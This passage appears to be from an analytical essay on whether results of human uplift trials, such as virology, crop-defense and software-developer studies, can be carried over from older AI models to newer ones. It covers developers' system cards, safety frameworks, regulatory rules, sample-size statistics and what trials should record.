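The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is uncertain too. Anthropic calls the Mythos Preview protocols "significantly better" than the control group's but only better "on average" than those written with Opus 4.6, so the gap between the models was probably not statistically significant. If the number of failures had a standard deviation of 3 within each group, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 0.4 more failures with Mythos Preview to 5.0 fewer.

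Because the two models shared a control group, the control group's score cancels when we subtract one model's uplift from the other's. Mythos Preview's extra uplift is therefore 2.3 fewer failures, provided the groups were comparable. The same subtraction doesn't work for Opus 4.5 because it had a different control group and a longer deadline.

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the number of failures in people's protocols fell by about a third, but benchmark scores rose by differing amounts. Scores on two automated virology tasks rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 and from 0.91 to 0.94, while scores on a test of practical virology questions with images rose more, from 0.48 to 0.57. A forecaster would have had to know in advance which benchmark to use to predict the fall in failures.

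### The exercises that replaced it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, two months after the Mythos Preview card, no longer includes the virology protocol trial. It gives most weight to a different exercise, in which six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using LLMs. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease.

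Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, and calls this the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 was close to its threshold for help with novel weapons. However, no team worked without the model, so the exercise cannot show how far ahead the specialists would otherwise have been. There were also only six teams, and if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take both top places by chance one time in five.

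Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a repeat of the crop task with three generalist teams and two specialist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Someone forecasting from the earlier trial would have been right to expect a close result but wrong to expect the generalists to win again. Both trials' results are consistent with a small or nonexistent gap between generalists and specialists who have the model.

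The task changed again for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card, quotes results from one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that submissions made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for those made with Opus 5.5. For the crop task with Mythos 5, the average estimate had been 72.5 days. Because the tasks were different, the drop from 72.5 to 15 does not show whether the model became less helpful.

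These estimates replace a control group with an opinion about what a control group would have done. Of the 16 participants in each Mythos 5.2 scenario, 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in the time available without the model. They may be right, but people have badly misjudged this before.

### METR's developers a year later

In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterward that it had cut it by 20%.

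The second trial's estimates, given earlier, are easier to interpret next to the first one's.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

A forecast that the effect would stay the same would have had the wrong sign. Neither of the later estimates can be distinguished from zero, but both differ from the first result by more than chance would easily explain. For the returning developers, AI multiplied task time by 1.19 in the first trial and by 0.82 in the second, so the multiplier fell by about 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. A narrow confidence interval in the first trial would not have prevented the forecasting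 error, because it covers only uncertainty about the effect of the old tools.

Comparing returning developers across the two trials keeps the people the same, but it doesn't isolate the effect of newer models. By the second trial, these developers had more practice with AI and were starting to use agents, and METR was paying them less.

The bigger problem, as noted earlier, is that many developers stayed away or held back the tasks where they most wanted AI, so the trial measured the effect only on the remaining tasks. In an invented case, suppose developers submit 70% of their tasks and AI saves 18% of the time on those, while on the 30% they keep back it would save 50%. If all tasks take equally long, the average saving is

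$$0.7 \times 18\% + 0.3 \times 50\% \approx 28\%$$

and the trial would report 18%. No reweighting can recover the missing 10 points if developers hold back every task of a certain kind, since the trial then has no data on such tasks. This is a failure of overlap, and it gets worse as the AI improves, because the more useful the tool, the fewer people will agree to give it up. A series of trials could show uplift leveling off while it was in fact still growing.

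Biology trials may have less of this problem, since a paid novice in a laboratory has no daily work for the trial to disrupt. But if most participants already think a task is impossible without the model, recruits for an internet-only arm may soon be harder to find and less motivated.

### Inheriting a bound from a stronger model

Developers release models much faster than anyone repeats trials, so they often reason from an earlier model. Their reasoning takes two forms with very different requirements. Let $U_{\text{old}}$ be the tested model's uplift on a dangerous task and $L$ the highest uplift the company will accept. If the new model is weaker than the tested one, the argument is

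$$U_{\text{new}} \le U_{\text{old}} \le L$$

and it needs only the right order. If the new model is stronger, the argument has to be

$$U_{\text{new}} \le U_{\text{old}} + \Delta \le L$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that uplift could have risen. That requires a number, and an old trial by itself does not supply one, as the discussion of bounds showed.

Anthropic has used the first argument several times in 2026. It says its conclusions about automated AI research for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 relied on a bound "inherited from a more capable prior model". Its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model as the company's most capable Sonnet but not an advance on its larger models. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, describes the model as not more capable "overall" than Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

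The transport assumption is that a model with lower general capability also gives people less help with the dangerous task. This is plausible, since the same skills matter for many tasks, but a ranking by general capability need not hold for every task. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, yet it did worse than both on one automated biosecurity test. Anthropic later doubted that this test was very informative about real biological success, so the exception may not matter in practice.

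Opus 5 is a harder case because its capabilities are so close to those of the models above it. *Claude Opus 5*, another review of an Anthropic system card, reports that it matched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many evaluations and beat them on some. The review also describes it as weaker on the most concerning tasks, including biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If so, the safety argument should rest on those tasks rather than on overall capability.

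Even on a single test, which model scores higher can depend on how the company runs it. On the original version of the virology test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the test to suit newer models' settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic reasonably does not consider such differences meaningful, but then the test cannot establish which model is weaker and no longer supports the inequality above.

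Who has access can also change between models. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were available to everyone. A less capable model could lead to more total harm if many more people use it. Anthropic's assessment of misaligned behavior accounts for this by adding two routes to harm for generally released models that it had not needed to consider for Mythos Preview. An uplift comparison should also account for the number of users, because an upper limit on the help each person gets doesn't limit how many people get it.

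Any uncertainty in an earlier conclusion also carries over to conclusions that rely on it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for automated AI research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Given the order of release, Mythos Preview was probably the stronger model behind the conclusions for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If so, any mistake about it would have affected both, and the three favorable conclusions would amount to one piece of evidence.

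Safeguards produce an unusual case of transport. When Fable 5's filters detect a restricted biology question in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers in its place, so an uplift study of Opus 4.8 would be the right one to consult for those questions. This holds only when the filter works. The service for software developers instead blocks the request by default and gives no replacement answer.

Developers may need to carry results over even within a single release. Anthropic ran its uplift trials of both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on an earlier snapshot of the model, with safeguards removed, although the crop exercise used the final version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it used a snapshot for Mythos Preview because such trials take longer than automated tests, and it used automated scores to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the final version. For Mythos 5, it made no direct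 comparison but expected the two to be broadly similar. If the snapshot is at least as helpful as the released model, the trial gives an upper limit on the released model's uplift. But the snapshot may be less helpful, because training continues after it is taken and the version without safeguards still refused or underperformed on a few dangerous tasks.

### Claiming that a stronger model is still safe

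For a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic supplements the old result with new evaluations and asks how they change its last overall risk assessment. With Mythos Preview, it found large gains in capability but judged the risk from known biological weapons to be effectively similar, given its safeguards.

In the virology trial, Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which is 2.5 above that threshold. The average had fallen by 2.3 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. With an equal improvement, users of the next model would have averaged 2.0, just above the threshold. So the trial could have supported a claim about one more generation at most, and only if progress didn't speed up. The next frontier model was Mythos 5, for which Anthropic reported no such trial.

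A developer can also estimate $\Delta$ from the trend across earlier models. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved in earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on background knowledge of earlier models and on signs that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

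METR (2026) relied still more on such information for Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence was what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and its own knowledge of trends and previous models. It had ten business days of access to run its own tests. This approach may well be the best use of ten days, but a trend gives only an expected result, and the $\Delta$ in the safety argument also has to cover an unexpectedly large improvement.

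It is also unclear which trend to use. The Mythos 5 system card puts the model on the expected trendline in its summary, but later reports that the model departs from the historical trend about as much as Mythos Preview did. Both can be true if the expected trendline already includes the jump to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 would have surprised only forecasters who left Mythos Preview out of the trend.

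The same kind of evidence led to a dispute over Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided that the model falls short of the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks where answers can be checked, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based this on what it knew on September 23, before it completed a separate assessment with much more inside information. Mowshowitz reports that the later assessment put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 had rested partly on seeing no sustained doubling caused by AI. The estimate of 1.9 for Mythos 5.2 is just under a doubling, but a range that extends to 3 does not rule one out.

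The threshold can change between models. In April, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant groups. The company conceded that, read literally, this wording already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise it. By June, the test was whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since its previous report. The revision may be an improvement, but because the April and June tests differ, a finding that a model is below one threshold can't be used as evidence that a model is below the other.

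### Rules for when to test again

Companies and regulators have written several rules for deciding when an earlier assessment still applies. Each contains a transport assumption, usually an unstated one.

Anthropic's policy now relies less on numerical thresholds. In 2024 it called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. In April this meant the models in the last overall risk report, but by June it meant every model whose risks the company had publicly analyzed. Anthropic sometimes publishes an analysis voluntarily, which can raise the level the next model has to exceed. Several modest increases in capability could therefore add up to a large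 one without any of them counting as significant.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A rule like this relies on dangerous uplift changing slowly within those limits. The persuasion experiments give a reason to doubt this, because later tuning seems to have made GPT-4o more persuasive without extra training compute, though the three-month limit is meant to catch such tuning. Google DeepMind also planned to set its warning levels below the dangerous levels, so that a model could improve somewhat between tests without reaching a dangerous level.

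OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every new frontier model, but incremental updates only if they bring an unexpected and significant rise in capability. This relies on the company noticing such a rise without doing the full assessment. Cheap automated tests can often detect one, but they would be less likely to show that people had become better at using the model's answers.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a company that follows it skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code was published. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other feature that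 would make it riskier. The company must also leave a margin for uncertainty.

This rule is close to a selection diagram in words, because the company has to consider differences in the model's design, tendencies, tools and safeguards, and claim that none increases the risk. The rule applies to one risk at a time, so low scores on programming cannot qualify a model on biology. Its weak point is the benchmarks. The code allows them to be lightweight, and they have the limits as surrogates described earlier. The code also accepts existing risk by allowing any older model that was on the market as a reference, since being on sale is not evidence of safety.

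American regulators handle medical AI differently. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the benefits and risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a sepsis alert on newer records if the alert's accuracy stays above a stated level.

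Such a plan works only if passing the test means patients are no worse off. This can be false, as in Chen and Oberst's simulation, where the more accurate model saved fewer lives.

| Rule | When earlier results can stand | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | The model is not significantly more capable | General capability ranks models by danger |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Compute and tuning have grown less than a set amount | Danger grows slowly within that amount |
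| OpenAI, 2025 | An update brings no unexpected rise in capability | The company would notice one |
| EU code, 2025 | Benchmarks are no higher and no known difference adds risk | Benchmarks and known features cover every route to harm |
| US change control plans | A planned change passes agreed tests | The tests predict effects on patients |

In the medical plans, unlike the others, the manufacturer commits to specific changes and passing scores before it sees the results. The plans also cover a narrower kind of change. A manufacturer can describe next year's retraining of a sepsis alert fairly exactly, but an AI developer often can't predict what a new frontier model will be able to do. The approach would fit a smaller version of an existing model, or an update to its safeguards, much better than a new generation of models.

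### Cost, speed and the margin of safety

The developers' best argument is that a trial is worth running only if its result could change a decision. Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. It already treats its recent frontier models as able to help people make known biological weapons, and it applies the corresponding safeguards without waiting for proof. Another trial showing substantial uplift would leave those safeguards in place. The important question is then how well the safeguards work, which a trial run without them cannot measure.

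Skipping trials of weaker models can also make the remaining trials more precise. In a trial like the virology exercise, with a standard deviation of 3, the average for a group of ten people has a standard error of about 0.95. With thirty people using the strongest model, it would fall to about 0.55. A company with enough money and time for thirty people may learn more from one trial of thirty than from three trials of ten, particularly if the models it skips really are weaker.

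This reasoning is sound only if the company acts as if the answer were unfavorable. Anthropic does so for known weapons. But it has concluded that its models remain below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, so a low estimate of the danger does affect its decisions in those areas. Even there, it sometimes leaves a margin of safety, as when it restricted Fable 5's answers on advanced biology despite judging the model below the novel-weapons threshold.

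Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross that threshold and thinks most of Anthropic's decisions of this kind are good, but objects that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgment without first saying what result would lead it to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would identify a sudden change in advance. Anthropic partly concedes the point in the Mythos Preview card, acknowledging that its judgments increasingly depend on subjective impressions because the models have saturated many of its objective tests.

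A stated trigger would take little effort and would be easy to check later. A company could exceed it and then explain why it disagreed with its own test, so the trigger would not have to settle the decision automatically. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether a model passed by a wide or narrow margin.

A developer that tests only its strongest models assumes that weaker models give less uplift, and it doesn't collect the data that could show otherwise. Participants made more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than a different group had with Opus 4.5. The difference may have been due to chance or the shorter deadline, but Anthropic found it only because it had run the trial on both models.

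## Data and design that make transport possible

Whether anyone can reuse a trial depends largely on what its organizers recorded. They can easily collect most of the useful records during the trial, but nobody can recreate them afterward.

### What to record

If a trial reports only that half of the participants with a model got correct advice and that 22.5% of all participants with the model succeeded, the success rate after correct advice could be anywhere from 0% to 45%. The report doesn't show how many of the people who succeeded had received correct advice. In the earlier worked example the rate was 40%, and calculating it requires a record of both the advice and the outcome for each participant.

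Those records should include each person's prior skill and experience with AI, since an analyst needs both to adjust for different users. Researchers should collect this information before random assignment, because access to a model can change how people answer. The wet-lab trial collected its baseline surveys at the fifth session, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. By then the LLM arm had been using LLMs for several days, which may have affected how its members described their earlier experience.

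A replay requires full transcripts, including uploaded files and a record of which model answered. Researchers also need to grade intermediate steps, which takes almost no effort on computer-based tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess at regular intervals, along with their confidence and running notes, to find out when a model helped and when it stopped helping.

Raw measurements are more useful than pass/fail results. After the wet-lab trial ended, but before anyone knew which arm each result came from, the organizers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original amount. They had given participants too little starting material to reach the original mark reliably. Pass rates from a later trial that used the original mark would not be comparable, but anyone with the measured amounts from both trials could apply the same mark to both.

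Researchers need to know what the control group used, as well as which websites it was permitted to use. In the wet-lab trial's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

### What the standards leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI companies should report chemical and biological benchmark tests. A company should name the exact model version it tested, list the active safeguards and explain any difference from the released model. It should also predict near-term performance, including how far later improvements might raise the model's abilities. Such a prediction is itself a transport claim. Uplift studies have only preliminary guidance, which draws on interviews with people who have run them.

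*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, from May 2026, covers human trials directly, with 33 guidelines.

| What to record | What it is for | STREAM's uplift guidance | May 2026 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior skill and AI experience | Adjusting for different users | Included, but not the timing | Included, before random assignment |
| Full transcripts | Measuring the successor's advice | Missing | Chat logs included |
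| Graded intermediate steps | Success rate after good advice | Missing | Missing |
| Model version, tools and safeguards | Defining one treatment version | Included | Version and prompts, but not safeguards |
| Control group's resources | Updating the comparison | Discussed, but not in the recommendations | Included |
| Linked individual outcomes | Separate success rates for each kind of person and advice | Missing | Included |

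One of the 2026 guidelines calls on researchers to map the path from an AI feature through the user's interaction and an "intermediate process" to the outcome. This map is nearly the uplift diagram, but no guideline requires scoring the intermediate process. An appendix suggests saying that a claim about a new model version "is uncertain and requires replication or transport analyses". The guidelines don't explain how to do a transport analysis or call on researchers to arrange for the tested model to stay available.

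*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish side-by-side scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If several trials reported all three, analysts could check how closely users' results follow the model's own score, which one trial of one model cannot show.

### Description or statistical power

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. The trial raises the question of whether detailed records can make up for having so few participants.

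Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and tests confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favor about a quarter of the time. With groups this small, only a gap of four or more people would have been statistically significant. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the final totals partly reflect their help.

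In preparatory sessions, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with video and speech, which repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed not to do this, but users said its answers were so long that reading them slowed the work. For transport, this is a reason to grade answers for ease of use as well as correctness.

The researchers argue from this experience that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. They prefer a detailed record of the number and type of mistakes at each stage. They also recommend splitting the task into segments that everyone attempts, even if they failed the previous one. In the wet-lab trial, only people who had grown cells could try to produce the virus, so its success rates for later steps come from a selected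 group.

The 2026 guidelines recommend nearly the opposite. They call for a sample-size calculation in advance and a P value below 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. Their reason is that early false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the 16 interviews described earlier, from *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner also urged researchers to estimate the size of effects instead of only testing their direction.

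The Los Alamos researchers are right that a significance test is a poor goal for ten people. But the transport formula requires success rates, and describing the red-button mistake doesn't establish how often such mistakes ruin the work. Even observing a rare event once can take many participants. For a threat actor with only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the researchers suggest a treatment group of about 100, so that the study can detect success that occurs about 1% of the time. A group of that size would still have a 37% chance of containing no such success. A small pilot is enough for deciding which arrows and nodes belong in the diagram, because observation is a good way to do that.

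### Why rare outcomes defeat small trials

Suppose 5% of the control group succeed and the model doubles this to 10%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.90}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 7.85 \times 55 \approx 432$$

so the trial needs 864 people. At the wet-lab trial's cost per participant, that would be about $11 million, though some costs would not grow with the number of people.

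A trial with 75 people per arm would have, on average, about four successes in one arm and seven or eight in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so the trial would detect this doubling of the success rate only about one time in five. A doubling is much easier to detect when success is common.

| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
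| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |

The wet-lab trial's organizers had planned for something close to the last row. They assumed that 58.5% of the internet arm would assemble DNA, but only 18% did. Anyone planning a trial of a difficult task faces the same problem, because the required sample size depends on a control-group success rate that nobody knows yet.

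Using the stricter 0.005 threshold raises the sample needed to detect a doubling from 5% to about 730 people per arm. Adjusting for different users relies on differences in effect between kinds of people. The 2026 guidelines note that testing for such a difference between two kinds of people takes roughly four times the sample, or about 1,700 per arm here at the ordinary threshold.

Measuring an earlier step greatly reduces the number of people a study needs. In the worked example, 30% of the control group and 80% of people with the successor received correct advice, while the predicted success rates were 15.5% and 33%. Detecting the difference in final success would take about 91 people per arm. Detecting the difference in advice would take 12 by the same formula, though a method suited to very small samples would require a few more.

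Even with that saving, the final estimate is imprecise because the bridging study relies on the old trial for the value of correct advice. If the old trial had 75 people per arm, about 60 of the 150 would have received correct advice. The 95% interval for the successor's uplift would then run from about 11 to 24 points, even if the bridging study measured advice perfectly.

### Designs that connect two models

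The most direct way to learn how models differ is to assign them at random within one trial. Zhang and colleagues offered participants several models but let them choose, so readers can't tell from the results which model helped most. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people with several models can use one to check another, which may raise their performance but makes the study less useful for assessing any single model. Randomly assigning each person one model avoids both problems. It also lets researchers compare how often people succeed after correct advice from each model, which tests the assumption behind leaving a selection node off the outcome.

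A trial of a new model can include an arm that uses the old one. In a hypothetical example, researchers test a model in 2025 and include it again in a 2027 trial of its successor.

| Success rate | 2025 trial | 2027 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 15% | 22% |
| Old model | 25% | 30% |
| New model | Not tested | 45% |

Success with the old model rose from 25% in 2025 to 30% in 2027, so something other than the model had changed, such as users' skill. The new model accounts for the other 15 points of the rise to 45%. Without the old-model arm, an analyst might credit the new model with all 20 points. Analysts can also use the repeated arm to test the adjustment methods. If reweighting the 2025 results to match the 2027 participants predicts the old model's 30%, the recorded traits probably explain the change. If it doesn't, any prediction about 2027 based on the 2025 results is doubtful.

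An old-model arm may be easier to fill than one with no AI, since people who refuse to give up AI might accept an older model. Companies could sometimes create one with little extra work. An academic told Paskov and colleagues that firms often release products in phases anyway. If chance decided who got the new model first, the people still waiting would serve as the old-model arm, though this design suits office work better than dangerous tasks.

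If every trial compares a new model only with its immediate predecessor, errors build up along the chain. If each comparison has a standard error of 3 points, the sum of four has a standard error of 6. Including the same reference model in every trial avoids this, because the newest model is then compared with it directly. An open-weight model would be a sensible choice because researchers can store their own copy, which no company can withdraw.

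Researchers who study closed models depend on the developer for access. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they wanted versions to stay fixed for the length of a study, and identifiers that cover the whole configuration as well as the model. The developer could let approved researchers use an old version in a secure environment without keeping it on public sale.

A bridging study is also much easier if the organizers plan it before the original trial starts. They can prepare the grading in advance and ask participants for permission to put their questions to later models. Asking two years later could mean tracing every participant.

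### Private, secret and hazardous records

The 2026 guidelines recommend depositing anonymized individual data in a public archive, but this is often impossible for an uplift study of a dangerous task. Eight weeks of conversations may reveal who a participant is and may contain instructions that would help a malicious reader. Removing names doesn't completely solve either problem. Publishing the questions and answer keys could also spoil a replay, because developers may train later models on them.

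Commercial secrecy also limits the available evidence. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee complained that companies often don't disclose in their model reports whether participants had a day or a week. Researchers can negotiate a contractual right to publish, but a team that depends on the developer for access to the model has little bargaining power. The wet-lab trial's organizers published their registration, analysis plan and code, but their data statement lists no transcripts or individual results.

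Secure access is a partial solution when study details are too hazardous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of public reports and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which would then add its own statement. The reanalysis of the wet-lab trial's notebooks shows how much outside researchers can learn from a study's records.

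Most transport calculations wouldn't require the institute to share the transcripts. It could run each new model on the stored questions and publish the share of correct answers for each level of user skill. From the old trial, it could publish a table of how many people succeeded in each arm, by skill and quality of advice. Outsiders would still have to trust the grading, so the institute is a better custodian of the data than a developer with a product to release. In a trial of 150 people, some cells of the table would hold only one or two participants, which would weaken their privacy and make the estimates less precise.

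Stored questions would also make it practical to test every release. Some AI safety researchers propose rerunning published experiments whenever a new model appears, which is fairly cheap if the experiments involve only models. The Los Alamos researchers consider human trials too slow for this. They recommend running a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, to establish where uplift occurs, and then building benchmarks around those points. Such benchmarks would track the kinds of help that mattered in the original trials but miss any new kinds, so the large trials would need to be repeated periodically.

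### From an old result to a decision

The following procedure starts with the cheaper options. It works best if the decision-maker has already written down what level of uplift would change the decision.

1. Name what changed. Check the model's answers, safeguards and tools, then the users' skill and the control group's resources. State which population, date and control condition the decision concerns.
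2. Draw the diagram. Put a selection node on every mechanism that may have changed, and write a reason for each variable left without one. Someone who has taught novices in a laboratory should try to find fault with those reasons.
3. Check which terms are measured. Derive the transport formula and note, for each term, whether the old trial or the new setting supplies it. Check overlap as well, particularly for the successor's best advice.
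4. Carry the result over if every term is already available. This will usually be because only the mix of users, or the mix of tested models, has changed.
5. Bridge if the missing terms describe something that researchers can measure before the final outcome, such as how often people get correct advice. Include a current control group, and follow a few people to the end of one step to check that they use the advice as well as before.
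6. Bound the effect if a term is still missing, or if the decision can't wait for the bridging study. Suppose a company will add safeguards at an uplift of 25 points. A range of 10 to 20 points settles the matter, provided the assumptions behind it are credible, but a range of 10 to 60 does not.
7. Rerun the trial if the range includes the level that would change the decision. Keep an old-model arm, and if a full trial is too expensive, begin with the step whose unknown success rate does most to widen the range. Until the results arrive, the company has to choose its safeguards knowing that uplift could be as high as 60 points.
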